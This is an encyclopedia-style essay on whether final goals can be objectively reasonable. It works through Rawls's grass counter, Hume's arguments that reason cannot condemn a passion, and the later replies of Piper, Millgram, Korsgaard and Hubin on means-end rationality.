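# Whether goals can be objectively reasonable

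## What it means to call a goal unreasonable

Practical reason is the capacity to decide what to do by reflecting on it. Philosophers mostly agree that it applies to the choice of means. For example, someone who wants to catch a train, knows where the station is and walks the other way has made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether it also applies to goals. People often call goals stupid, pointless or crazy. But according to one tradition, usually traced to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, we can use reason to judge only beliefs and means, so no goal is reasonable or unreasonable in itself.

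A standard test case comes from the political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Rawls imagined a man who is intelligent enough to earn his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Many people will feel that something has gone wrong, but it is hard to say what. The man might have a false belief about what the counting will achieve, he might be neglecting something he wants more, or he might be ill. Or perhaps counting grass is not worth devoting a life to. In that case the fault lies in the goal itself, unless the judgment only reflects the tastes of the people making it.

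### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal. A goal can be both, as when a runner enjoys running and also wants to stay healthy. To tell which kind a goal is, one can keep asking "what for?" until the answers run out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts anything that may help bring about an end as a means, even if it doesn't cause the end: flicking a switch causes a room to light up, but playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it. By this test, the grass counter's mathematics is an instrumental goal because it pays for his food, and the counting is his final goal, though most people would have expected the reverse.

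Everyday complaints about stupid goals usually concern instrumental ones. A woman who tells her brother that it is stupid to want an expensive watch probably means that the watch will not win him the admiration he wants. The same encyclopedia entry gives a clearer case, in which a drinker wants a gin and tonic and sets out to mix tonic with the contents of a bottle that in fact holds petrol. Drinking that mixture is a terrible goal, and the fact that the bottle holds petrol is enough to show it. In another case from the entry, a smoker wants health more than anything else but intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette. The cigarette may not be a means to anything, but the criticism works in a similar way, by pointing to something the smoker wants more. The critic does not need a view about what is worth wanting in any of these cases, so a follower of Hume can make all three criticisms.

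Rawls first looked for a criticism of this sort. He suggested that the man might be peculiarly neurotic, might have acquired an aversion to human company early in life, and might count grass to avoid dealing with people. Counting would then be an instrumental goal, and a friend could ask whether it was a good way to get what he wanted, or whether he would be happier without the aversion. Rawls then set this explanation aside and supposed that the man's nature is to enjoy counting and nothing else, and that there is no feasible way to change him.

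Other writers have ruled out more of the mistakes that might explain the man's goal. James Griffin, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), added that the man accepts that nobody is interested in his totals and that they have no use, and that he commits no logical error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* makes the counter a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all about her other options and still has an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. These additions leave a final goal that rests on no mistake, and the two sides begin to disagree only at that point.

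### Being incoherent and lacking a reason

Words like "irrational" and "unreasonable" can express two different criticisms. One is that a person's attitudes are incoherent, meaning that their beliefs, preferences and intentions do not fit together, whether or not any of them is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so he must get on his bike now, but does not intend to get on his bike. His attitudes are incoherent whether or not the groceries are worth having.

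The other charge is that a person has no normative reason for what he wants or does. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of wanting or doing something, as opposed to what actually moves someone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality uses the example of a madman to distinguish being incoherent from lacking a reason to act. More than anything else, he wants to set off a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button is the only way to start one, and he intends to press it. His attitudes are fully coherent, since his intention fits his belief and both fit his strongest desire. Everyone else would be better off if he became incoherent. His coherence leaves open whether he has a reason to press the button.

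On a desire-based theory, a madman who wants a nuclear war has reason to press a button that he knows would start one, because what an agent has reason to do depends in the end on what that agent wants. On a value-based theory, this depends instead on what is worth wanting, whether or not the agent wants it. Nuclear war is presumably not worth wanting, so the madman has no reason to aim at it, and knowing what the button does gives him no reason to press it.

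Desire-based theories can take a subjective or an objective form, and the drinker with the bottle of petrol shows the difference. In the subjective form, her reasons depend on what would satisfy her strongest desires given what she believes, so she ought to mix the drink. In the objective form, they depend on what would satisfy those desires given how things really are, so she ought not to. Her attitudes are coherent either way. A desire-based theory is therefore different from the demand for coherence, even though both begin from what the agent happens to want.

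Some philosophers go further and doubt that coherence matters in its own right, a doubt that the example of the madman makes easy to take seriously. Kiesewetter points out in *Review of Fitting Things Together* that if rationality consists in coherence between one's mental states, it is an open question whether anyone has a reason to be rational.

The grass counter is as coherent as the madman, but harmless. He would be incoherent if he intended to finish the park square by dusk, believed that he had to start at once, and stayed in bed, but Rawls does not describe him that way. So a critic who calls his goal unreasonable must mean that he lacks normative reason to pursue it. The critic should also say whether he has no reason at all to count grass, or has some reason, such as the pleasure of it, but a much stronger reason to do something else with so able a mind.

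### Three claims inside one slogan

Put bluntly, the sceptical position is that there are no reasonable goals, only goals. This slogan conflates three claims, and a person can accept one without the others.

**Goals are not true or false.** The grass counter's goal of counting the blades in a lawn differs in this way from his belief that there are forty thousand of them, which can be false. Beliefs are meant to fit the world, so a person who finds that the world differs from his belief is under pressure to change the belief. A person with an intention tries to change the world to match it. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) gives the example of an intention to go shopping on Wednesday. Nobody drops that intention on noticing that he hasn't gone shopping yet; he goes when Wednesday comes. Philosophers call this difference between beliefs and intentions a difference in "direction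 of fit".

It is fairly easy to grant that goals have no truth value, but little follows from this directly, because people fault attitudes on grounds other than falsehood. The cyclist who will not get on his bike has a defective set of attitudes even if all his beliefs are true. Wallace and Kiesewetter also mention fear, which is fitting in the face of imminent danger but irrational towards something a person knows to be harmless. A Humean can answer that both are failures of fit between one attitude and another, and that a single goal, taken alone, is therefore still beyond criticism. That answer may be right, but it needs an argument beyond the fact that goals have no truth value.

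**Reason neither requires nor forbids any final goal.** This is the modern Humean view (whether Hume himself held it is a separate matter), and most of the philosophical dispute concerns this part of the slogan. Wallace and Kiesewetter explain that Humeans who think no single end can be criticised by itself can still criticise one of an agent's ends in light of the others. A person's desire for leisure, for example, may have to give way if it would wreck a career that matters more to them. Humeans rule out appeals to a standard that does not come from the agent's own ends. The grass counter has one overriding end and no competing ones, so Humeans cannot criticise that end in this way.

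**Calling a goal unreasonable reports or expresses the speaker's values.** If a neighbour says that counting grass is unreasonable and is *reporting* her values, she means something like "I disapprove of counting grass", which is true if she does disapprove. If she is *expressing* her values, her remark is more like a groan, and is not true or false in the ordinary way. Expressivists hold the second view of normative judgments in general, while realists hold that there are facts about what people have reason to do, and that those facts make such judgments right or wrong.

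An argument for one part of the slogan does not establish the whole. A realist can accept the point about direction of fit and reject the rest. He can agree that the grass-counter's goal is neither true nor false, but hold that the judgment "he has no good reason to count grass" is true. An expressivist can sincerely call the goal unreasonable, since on her theory doing so expresses opposition to it, and so she need not agree that all final goals are on a par. A Humean can hold that the neighbour's verdict is an ordinary claim about what reason demands, and that it is false.

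### Three kinds of standard

Calling a goal reasonable or unreasonable means judging it by some standard. Under an objective standard, whether a goal is reasonable does not depend on what the agent or the person judging it values. Under an agent-dependent standard, it depends on the agent's own values, perhaps after correction or reflection. Under an observer-dependent standard, it depends on the values of the person making the judgment.

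Rawls's own standard is agent-dependent. A person's plan of life is rational if it is consistent with the principles of rational choice, applied to all the relevant features of his situation, and if, among the plans that pass this test, it is the one he would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. His aims are rational if that plan encourages and provides for them. The grass counter can meet this standard, and Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for him, or, more exactly, that his good depends on a plan that gives counting an especially prominent place.

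Rawls believed that, other things being equal, people generally prefer activities that are more complex and draw on more of their abilities. He called this the Aristotelian Principle and treated it as a psychological fact. He introduced the grass counter to show that his definition of a person's good would hold even if the principle were false of some people. The principle makes such a man surprising, but Rawls's definition depends only on what the man himself would choose, so being unlike other people is not a defect by that standard.

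Griffin reached the opposite verdict. He thought it unlikely that we would see fulfilling this "crazy aim" as making the man's life better in itself, apart from sparing him the tension of a frustrated obsession. He concluded that what someone desires matters much more than the fact that they desire it, and he moved towards a list of things that enhance a life, such as happiness, accomplishment, knowledge and deep personal relations. But Rawls's man enjoys counting, whereas Griffin described only an aim, so anyone who puts happiness on the list has to grant that counting does Rawls's man some good.

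| Standard | What it measures the goal against | Verdict on the grass counter |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What is worth wanting, whoever is asking | Unreasonable if counting has no value of its own, as Griffin thought; partly redeemed if the pleasure has value |
| Agent-dependent | What the man would choose with full information and careful thought | Reasonable, as Rawls concluded, provided that no neurosis or mistake lies behind it |
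| Observer-dependent | What the person judging him values | Unreasonable to a neighbour who prizes achievement; reasonable to a fellow counter |

Rawls and Griffin were asking what is good for the man, which is close to, but not the same as, what he has reason to want. Giving to charity may be well worth doing even if it leaves the donor worse off. The difference hardly matters for a solitary grass counter, whose counting does nothing for anyone else, but it would matter a good deal for the madman.

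The example probably cannot show by itself which standard is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on well-being describes the case as philosophical "bedrock", where some readers will accept that the life of counting is best for the counter if he really is informed and free of neurosis, and others will not. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that the Humean model treats such ends as at most psychiatrically pathological and otherwise places them outside rational evaluation, although pathology and irrationality seem connected. This objection has less force against Rawls's example, because he asks us to imagine the man without the neurosis. But his stipulations do not address Piper's broader worry that if only the desires a person already has can justify a goal, no philosophical argument could justify him in adopting a goal that serves none of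 them.

Something that is not objective in the sense just defined need not be a matter of opinion. Whether a key fits depends on the lock, but it is still a fact that a particular key fits the front door and not the cellar, and a person can be wrong about it. Rawls made the same point about watches and assassins. A good watch keeps accurate time, given what people want watches for. A good assassin has the skills that it is rational to want in an assassin, given what assassins do, and one can say so without approving of assassination.

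Agent-dependent verdicts on goals are facts of this kind. What the grass counter would choose after careful thought does not depend on his neighbour's opinion of him, and he could be wrong about it himself. But facts about fit do not settle which lock anyone ought to open. A believer in objective standards thinks that question also has an answer, while a Humean thinks it has none for final goals.

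The dispute also bears on whether intelligence can be measured objectively. Intelligence is usually defined as success in achieving goals, so anyone measuring it has to decide which goals to count. If no goal is more reasonable than any other, it is unclear what could make that decision correct.

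## Hume's argument that reason cannot condemn a goal

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot condemn a goal. He used "reason" to mean the capacity to find out what is true or false, and "passion" to mean any desire, aversion or emotion, so wanting something for its own sake counts as a passion.

Hume's opponents thought that reason could show people what to aim at as well as how to get it. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, names two of them, the British philosophers Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston. Clarke held that reason perceives unchanging facts about which acts are right, and that denying these facts offends against reason in the same way as asserting an obvious contradiction. Wollaston held that actions assert things, and that immoral actions assert falsehoods. On his view, a man who rides off on his neighbour's horse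 in effect declares that the horse is his own.

Hume argued against this tradition in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion. He gave two arguments, one about what moves people and the other about what can be true or false.

### The argument from motivation

Hume's argument about what moves people has seven steps:

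1. All reasoning is about either relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or matters of fact, above all what causes what.
2. Reasoning about relations between ideas never moves anyone to act by itself.
3. Reasoning about causes and effects moves a person only if he already cares about the cause or the effect.
4. So reason alone never moves anyone to act.
5. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can hold back a passion.
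6. If reason could supply such an impulse, then reason alone could move someone to act.
7. So reason cannot hold back a passion.

Hume illustrated the point about mathematics with a merchant who adds up his accounts with a customer. The merchant wants to know how much money will settle the debt, and without a purpose like this the total would not matter to him. Knowledge of causes also provides no motive by itself. A man who learns that rain flattens grass has no motive to act unless he cares about grass or something that flattened grass would affect. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

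Hume's argument seems to conflict with ordinary experience. A student who wants to stay in bed may get up and revise because she thinks she ought to, and most people would say that her reason had overcome her desire. Hume replied that another passion had overcome it. Calm passions, such as benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general desire for what is good, can determine what a person does while causing very little disturbance in the mind. Reasoning also causes little disturbance, so people who go by how things feel mistake a calm passion for reason. On this account, the student's calm desire to do well overcomes her more violent desire to sleep. Hume took strength of mind to be the tendency of calm passions to prevail over violent ones, and he thought that nobody has it all the time.

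This explains how people could be wrong about what moves them, but it doesn't show that they are. A rationalist can agree that the student has a calm desire to do well and ask where that desire came from. If she formed it by thinking about what was worth doing, then reasoning gave her a new desire, and the third step of the argument is false.

Philosophers still disagree about that step. Sinhababu (2009) defends a modern version, on which reasoning can give people new desires only by drawing on desires they already have. He notes that if reason could create desires without doing so, it would look more like the master of the passions than their slave. *Moral Motivation*, an essay based on a chapter of the book *Ethical Intuitionism*, argues instead that reason sometimes leads people to moral judgments, which can move them to act regardless of what they desire.

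This is hard to settle by looking at cases. If a juror becomes convinced that the accused is innocent and changes his vote to his own disadvantage, a rationalist will say that the judgment moved him, and a Humean will say that he already wanted to be fair. The Humean can always find a desire of this kind. Piper (1988) points out in *Hume on Rational Final Ends* that, for Hume, adopting an end is enough to show that someone desires it. But that makes the claim that all action involves desire close to a tautology, and it doesn't tell us whether the juror's desire came before or after his reasoning.

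*The Passions of David Hume* points out that elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume allowed that mere ideas can sometimes motivate and said that belief is almost always needed to excite a passion. Piper thinks these remarks are consistent with his argument. In her example, she finds a cherry pie on the table and walks towards it. She would not have walked over if she hadn't found the pie, but she would also have stayed where she was if she had found it and not wanted any. So Piper calls the discovery a necessary condition of her walking over, not something that motivated her. This is a reasonable defence of Hume's consistency, but it gives little support to his conclusion, since a rationalist will deny that all cases are like the pie.

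The claim that all reasoning is about relations between ideas or matters of fact has a more basic problem. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, objects that anyone who believes in practical reasoning will regard it as a third kind, and so will reject the claim at once. According to Mason, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard similarly complains that Hume's doubts about whether reason can move people depend on a prior restriction on what reason can be about, and that he gives no separate argument for this restriction.

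The argument is about causes. Even if every step is sound, it would show only that reason cannot oppose a passion, and a referee can correctly call a foul without being able to stop the player. Hume needs another premise to get from "reason cannot hold back this desire" to "reason cannot condemn it". Many later philosophers have added what Kong (2013), in *Hume and Practical Reason*, calls internalism, the requirement that a person's reasons connect with motives he already has. Hume instead gave a second argument.

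### The argument from representation

Hume started from the idea that beliefs are copies of things, and are false when the copy doesn't match. Passions, he thought, aren't copies of anything:

1. Something can conflict with truth or reason only by misrepresenting how things are.
2. A passion does not represent anything.
3. So no passion can conflict with truth or reason.

In support of the second premise, Hume compared being angry with being thirsty, sick or more than five feet tall. These are all conditions a person can be in. A man's height can't be mistaken in the way that his belief about it can.

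Hume knew that people call passions unreasonable, and he allowed it in two cases. In one, the passion rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when a man lies awake in fear of a burglar but the noise he heard was his cat. In the other, a person acting on a passion chooses means that won't achieve what he wants, because he is wrong about causes and effects. But Hume added that, strictly speaking, even in these cases only the false judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. He expected the passion to disappear once the person saw the mistake. Someone who longs for a piece of fruit because he expects it to be delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't.

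Hume thought that if a passion involves neither mistake, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". Nor did he think it contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease, or to prefer what he admits is a lesser good for himself to a greater one. He found this last preference no more surprising than a well-placed one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds.

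Hume meant that a person could have any of these preferences without making a factual mistake, not that he recommended them. The same is true of Rawls's grass counter, who knows exactly what he is doing and what it will achieve. The example of the lesser good also shows a difference between Hume and many of his modern followers. On a desire-based theory, someone who chooses his own ruin against his strongest desires acts unreasonably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality points out that Hume's words rule out this criticism unless the choice rests on a false belief.

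### Do passions represent anything?

The premise that passions represent nothing is hard to accept as it stands. Piper observes that we hope *for* something, fear something, and despair *of* something. A knotted stomach and a racing heart can accompany grief, fear or disgust, and we can tell which one a person feels only if we know what the feeling is about, such as a friend's death, a threat of violence, or a carcass in a butcher's window. Hume's own examples also involve passions about something, since nobody could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger without some idea of both.

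Piper argues that a desire could then involve a mistake if a person wants something that could not exist because it is self-contradictory. Her example is wanting to be fashionably thin and also to eat Black Forest gateau on demand, which is perhaps not a strict contradiction but is close enough to show the idea. The preference about the scratched finger passes this test, so she thinks Hume was right that it isn't contrary to reason, though for the wrong reason. The test excludes very little, because it requires only that a goal be something a person could have as a goal.

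Millgram traces Hume's odd view of passions to his theory of how thoughts come to be about things. Hume took ideas to be something like pictures, which represent what they resemble and derive from. A belief that there is a golden mountain and a daydream about one would then involve the same picture, so Hume distinguished them by saying that the belief is more vivid. But desire has no place on a scale of vividness. Making a belief more vivid, for example by finding more evidence for it, doesn't turn it into a desire, and making a desire less vivid doesn't turn it into a belief. If only vividness can distinguish one kind of picture from another, then desires can't be pictures.

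In an appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume admitted that he had been wrong to think that ideas of the same object can differ only in vividness. Millgram concludes that people who reject Hume's theory of ideas, as nearly everyone now does, can't keep using the argument that depended on it.

Modern Humeans can replace Hume's premise by granting that the grass counter's desire is about something, namely his counting the grass, but saying that it differs from a belief in its direction of fit. His desire isn't mistaken just because he hasn't counted the grass yet. This premise is better than Hume's because it explains why a goal can be about something without being true or false, and it doesn't rely on the comparison with being five feet tall.

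One could still object that wanting something means seeing it as good. If the grass counter's desire represents counting as worth doing when it isn't, then his desire is mistaken in much the same way as a false belief. Korsgaard holds a similar view about willing an end, which is more than desiring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a person must take an end to be good in some sense in order to will it. The entry also gives R. Jay Wallace's objection that people seem able to pursue ends in which they see nothing good. For example, a driver who tailgates a stranger out of spite may know there is nothing good about it.

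Even if desires always present their objects as good, Hume could reply, as he did in the case of the fruit, that the error is in the judgment that counting is worth doing and not in the desire to count. That judgment could be false only if there were a fact about whether counting is worth doing. So the objection succeeds only if there are facts about value that a desire could misrepresent.

### False goals and unsupported goals

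If passions are neither true nor false, then no goal is false. Hume drew the much stronger conclusion that reason cannot justify or condemn a goal. He relied on the assumption, which he spelled out later in the *Treatise*, that reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood. According to Mason, the philosopher John Broome regards this assumption as the flaw in Hume's argument. Millgram asks why someone who takes practical reasoning seriously should accept it, since it rules out from the start that a person could reason correctly to a new desire or intention.

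Hume's conclusion is doubtful even if reason only discovers truths. A bridge is neither true nor false, but an engineer can work out that it is unsafe and condemn it. A realist will say that reason can condemn the grass counter's goal in the same way, by discovering that he has no good reason to pursue it.

A Humean will answer that the engineer is relying on what people want from bridges, and that a final goal has no further purpose to be measured against. This reply shows that the bridge comparison can't establish that there are truths about which final goals are worth having. But Hume can't rule out such truths just by noting that goals are neither true nor false. He also has to argue that no truth about what is worth wanting is a relation of ideas or a matter of fact, the only things he thinks reasoning concerns.

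Hume's ally Francis Hutcheson reached the same conclusion by another argument, which Piper quotes. People give reasons for a subordinate goal by showing that it leads to an ultimate one. If the ultimate goal also needed reasons, Hutcheson argued, it would not be ultimate, and we would want one thing for the sake of another without end. This argument works if the only way to support a goal is to show that it serves a further goal. But a person who listens to music for its own sake may say that she does so because it is beautiful, which describes the music and doesn't name some further thing she hopes to get by listening. The two sides disagree about whether the music's beauty gives her a reason to listen, or whether calling it beautiful just describes what she happens to like.

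### The man on the windowsill

Hume's account of unreasonable passions also gives an odd result about the choice of means, where nearly everyone agrees that people can be irrational. Broome imagined a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the open window, yet sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that a person can fail to take the means to his end without having any false beliefs.

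If so, Hume has to say either that such a case is impossible or that the man is not irrational. The first answer is somewhat plausible here, because the singing makes one doubt that he really intends to live. It is harder to believe about the cases Korsgaard mentions, in which rage, depression or grief keeps people from doing what they know they need to do. A depressed man may intend to keep his job, know that he must answer a letter today to keep it, and leave the letter on the table.

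In the encyclopedia entry's opposite case, a driver wants to get to Memphis, believes on good evidence that staying on a certain road will take her there, and intends to stay on it. The road goes somewhere else. Hume would trace the fault to her judgment, but she is only misinformed, not irrational. So false belief doesn't seem to be what makes someone irrational. The man on the windowsill is irrational because his intention to live, his belief about the window and his failure to move don't fit together.

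This is a problem for Hume's view that only what is false can be contrary to reason, because the man's attitudes are at fault even though none of his beliefs is false. But this doesn't show that any final goal is at fault. A modern Humean can accept that people must be coherent, criticise the man for sitting there, and still hold that it is not contrary to reason for a person to coherently prefer to burn.

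### Did Hume believe in practical reason at all?

Because of cases like this, scholars disagree about whether Hume accepted even the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends. People often call the view that this is the only requirement of practical reason "Humean", but Millgram argues that Hume did not hold it. If Hume's two arguments are valid, each implies that there is no practical reasoning of any kind. A person can learn by reason that there is a ripe persimmon on top of the refrigerator, and if he wants a persimmon, he will normally come to want to fetch it. But this is just a fact about human psychology. On Millgram's reading, Hume sees no mistake in a man who wants the fruit, knows where it is and feels no inclination to get up, and he would see none in the man on the windowsill.

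The philosopher Jean Hampton agreed. In a passage that Kong quotes, she wrote that on Hume's view "there are no rational standards of action", so a person who fails to pursue his own ends does nothing wrong. Korsgaard reached this reading by a different route. As Mason sets it out, Korsgaard starts from the idea that a rational agent is guided by seeing that an action is rationally necessary. But Hume held that all necessity is causal. He can therefore describe how wanting an end causes someone to take the means, and can't say that the person must take them on pain of irrationality. (Korsgaard also argues that a requirement to take means makes sense only alongside a requirement on ends, which is a claim about practical reason in general and doesn't depend on how one reads Hume.)

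Elizabeth Radcliffe, by contrast, argues that Hume did have an instrumentalist theory. According to Kong, Radcliffe thinks the sceptical readers assume a Kantian conception of practical reason, on which reason must issue commands with its own authority, and then notice that Hume has no such conception. *Passion versus reason*, an article from Radcliffe's university, William & Mary, describes a later book in which she defends Hume's view that passion and reason are not opposed and that people need both to act. Kieran Setiya also objects to the sceptical reading. Kong rejects it too, but thinks that Hume's conception of practical reason goes beyond means and ends and includes putting into words the values that people in a society share.

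Part of this disagreement is about words. As Mason notes, if "practical reason" means only the capacity to direct one's actions after thinking about them, then denying that it exists means denying that people can direct their own lives, a very strange view to attribute to Hume. The sceptical readers make a narrower claim, that reasoning cannot end in a desire or an intention that a person would be irrational to lack. The *Treatise* seems to support them on this. Hume could easily have said that a person who chooses bad means has an unreasonable passion, but he explicitly says that only the judgment is unreasonable.

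Hume may have moved closer to instrumentalism later. Millgram finds an argument in the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that looks much more instrumentalist, and suggests that Hume could make it because he had loosened his theory of ideas. But Hume did not change his mind about final goals. In a passage of the *Enquiry* that Piper quotes, he denies that reason can ever account for the ultimate ends of human action.

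Modern Humeans can defend their view without Hume's authority. Hubin, writing as a Humean in *What's Special About Humeanism* (1999), says that Hume seems to have had no theory of practical rationality. But if the sceptical readers are right about the *Treatise*, its arguments are not much use to someone who thinks that reason requires only that we take the means to our ends. If those arguments worked, neither the man on the windowsill nor the grass counter could be criticised as irrational. A Humean who wants to criticise only the man on the windowsill needs a different argument.

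### Judging character by a general point of view

Hume thought that people can judge one another's characters, and that some of these judgments are better than others. Some scholars have therefore said that he had an account of rational final ends. Piper examined this suggestion because the alternative seemed to her hard to accept. Without such an account, Hume could not explain what is irrational about ends that seem irrational. Her examples include those of the billionaire Howard Hughes, who in his last years wanted to lie drugged in a dark, dirty, sealed room, watching old films, seeing nobody, and accumulating land and money.

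According to Hume, our approval or disapproval of someone's character comes from what we feel when we contemplate it, such as pleasure at their generosity or disgust at their cruelty. But these feelings vary with our position. A statesman who serves our own country today arouses warmer feelings than one who served another country long ago, even if we admit that their merits are equal. If everyone judged only from their own position, people could hardly talk to each other about character. So, Hume argued, we learn to judge from what he called a "steady and general" point of view, correcting for our own position much as we allow for distance when judging the size of something far away.

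Piper describes the correction in three steps. A person first sets aside what distinguishes her from other people, and what distinguishes those close to her from strangers. She then notices that she often changes places with others and has to exchange opinions with them. Finally, she uses this to form a more general view, based on interests that they all share. Throughout, she uses reason to learn what effects a trait like honesty usually has on other people. But those effects matter to her only if she cares about those people, at least a little.

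In one passage Hume says that "reason requires" such impartiality, but he immediately explains that by "reason" he means "nothing but a general calm determination of the passions". This apparent exception is therefore another case of people mistaking a calm passion for reason.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume offers a standard for judging ends. Rawls, in his lectures on the history of moral philosophy, read him as only describing how people fit means to ends. Tasset (2025), in *Humean Rationality*, argues against this reading. He thinks that Hume's "judicious spectator", the person who looks at things from the general point of view, supplies a normative theory that covers ends as well as means. Piper came to the opposite conclusion. She granted that the calm passions follow regular laws, and that the social rules people form from a general point of view are a rational way to get what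 they want. But she argued that regularity doesn't make something rational, since litmus paper also changes colour in acid in a regular way. In her view, the only limit Hume places on final ends is what human beings can want.

Piper seems to be right about reason, and Tasset seems to be right that Hume had a standard. The general point of view lets people assess ends and call some assessments biased, but the assessments come from sentiment. Someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no mistake of reason. But anyone who imagines living near him will be appalled by his character, even if he poses no danger to them. The grass counter would be judged less harshly because his counting harms nobody, though he might seem to be wasting his mathematical talent. Later expressivists developed this side of Hume's thought.

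This makes Hume's standard observer-dependent, even though it corrects for any particular observer's position. It relies on sympathy and on sentiments that Hume thought nearly all people share. Creatures without them could consider the same man from an equally general point of view, know the same facts about him, and feel no disapproval.

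## Whether means-end reasoning can do without a standard for ends

Many modern Humeans want to criticise the man on the windowsill but not the grass counter. To do so, they need a requirement to take suitable means, and perhaps to keep preferences consistent, that doesn't depend on a standard for ends. Korsgaard argues that there can be no requirement to take the means without requirements about ends. John Broome, who invented the man on the windowsill, argues that a consistency requirement rules out nothing until someone has judged which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. These arguments are independent, so a Humean who answers one still has to answer the other.

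### Korsgaard's argument

Suppose the grass counter keeps losing his place, and a friend tells him he ought to buy a tally counter. Even people who think the counting is pointless would probably agree. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) asked what gives this kind of "ought" its authority. She concluded that people can be required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they are required to have.

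Korsgaard's argument relies on the idea that a rule can guide people only if they could break it. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) gives the example of telling someone that he ought to see a dentist about a tooth. If people always do whatever they believe will get them what they want, this means only that he would go if he understood what a visit would achieve, which is a prediction rather than advice. If he stayed at home, he would be mistaken about teeth, but nothing would be wrong with his will.

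The rest of the argument, which Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, describes as one dilemma inside another, goes roughly as follows:

1. People must be able to break a requirement to take the means to their ends.
2. Nobody could break it if a person's ends were simply whatever he actually pursues, since anyone who neglected the means would no longer have the end.
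3. So a person's ends must differ from what he actually pursues.
4. One option is to say that his ends are what he has reason to want, which is already a standard for ends.
5. The other is to say that his ends are what he "really" wants, as opposed to what he thinks he wants or wants at the moment. But then he must be under a requirement to pursue what he really wants, even when something else tempts him.
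6. A requirement to pursue what one really wants is not a requirement about means. So on either option, practical reason requires more than taking the means.

Korsgaard distrusts the phrase "really wants". People sometimes say that an addict doesn't really want heroin, although in an ordinary sense he obviously does. She suspects that they think it is irrational for him to want it, and use the word "really" to assume this without saying so. That belief can't come from a principle about means, because such a principle leaves open what his ends should be.

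Korsgaard makes a similar objection to the view, common in economics, that rational people satisfy their desires as fully as possible overall. A woman may want to leave her job today and also want to own a house in ten years, and be unable to do both. She can use means-end reasoning to work out how to do either, but not to show that she should prefer whichever choice satisfies her desires most in total, since she may not care about the total. Korsgaard concludes that maximum satisfaction is itself a view of what is good for a person, which needs a defence like any other.

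If the grass counter has no reason to count grass, it is hard to see how needing a tally counter for the job could give him a reason to buy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality makes the general point that if the only true principle about reasons were that they pass from ends to means, there would be no practical reasons at all, because there would be nothing to pass on. The abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* calls it incoherent to think that practical reason requires only that we take the means to our ends.

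The argument doesn't establish which ends are required. Korsgaard further argues, from what it takes to be an agent, that the required ends include moral ones.

### Hubin's reply

Hubin denies that Humeans have to equate a person's ends with what she does. In his example, Amelia keeps saying things to her overbearing mother that start quarrels, even though she doesn't want to quarrel. Her conduct conflicts with her ends, so a Humean can advise her to stop.

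What Amelia pursues can also conflict with her ends. Suppose she most wants a healthy relationship with her mother and tries to get it by keeping the peace, when only standing up to her mother would work. Then she has reason to stop keeping the peace. A Humean can even give her a reason to get rid of a final goal. If a healthy relationship is impossible and she keeps wasting effort on it, she would achieve more of her other goals if she stopped caring about it. But this criticizes the goal only for hindering her other goals, and it would apply equally to an admirable goal.

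Hubin chooses to identify a person's ends with what she really wants, which he understands as what she values in itself. Korsgaard's complaint was that this requires adding that people ought to pursue what they really want. Hubin replies that this claim is just the Humean view, so adding it does not go beyond that view.

But Hubin grants that there is something in the complaint. He divides the Humean view into the claim that reasons pass from ends to means, which he thinks nobody should deny, and the claim that reasons come in the first place from what the agent wants or values. This second claim is not about means. Korsgaard is therefore right that Humeans need more than a means-end principle. It is another matter whether they need reasons for having the ends. Hubin sets out the difficulty as three claims:

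- Practical reason supports something only because it serves an agent's ends.
- Ends can't give us reasons for the means unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Final goals are neither rational nor irrational in themselves.

Anyone who accepts all three has to conclude that practical reason never supports anything. Hubin rejects the second, using a comparison with law. A parking rule may be valid because a council made it under powers granted by a statute, and the statute may be valid because a parliament passed it in the proper way. Eventually this chain reaches the basic rule that a society uses to settle what counts as law. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought that this rule had to be valid too, and that people must presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart replied that to call a law valid is to say that it meets the tests set by the basic rule, so the basic rule is neither valid nor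 invalid, and people simply accept it. He compared asking whether it is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

Hubin treats final goals in the same way. Buying a tally counter is "rationally advisable" for the man who counts blades of grass because it serves something he values in itself. His valuing of counting is a brute fact about his psychology and is neither advisable nor inadvisable.

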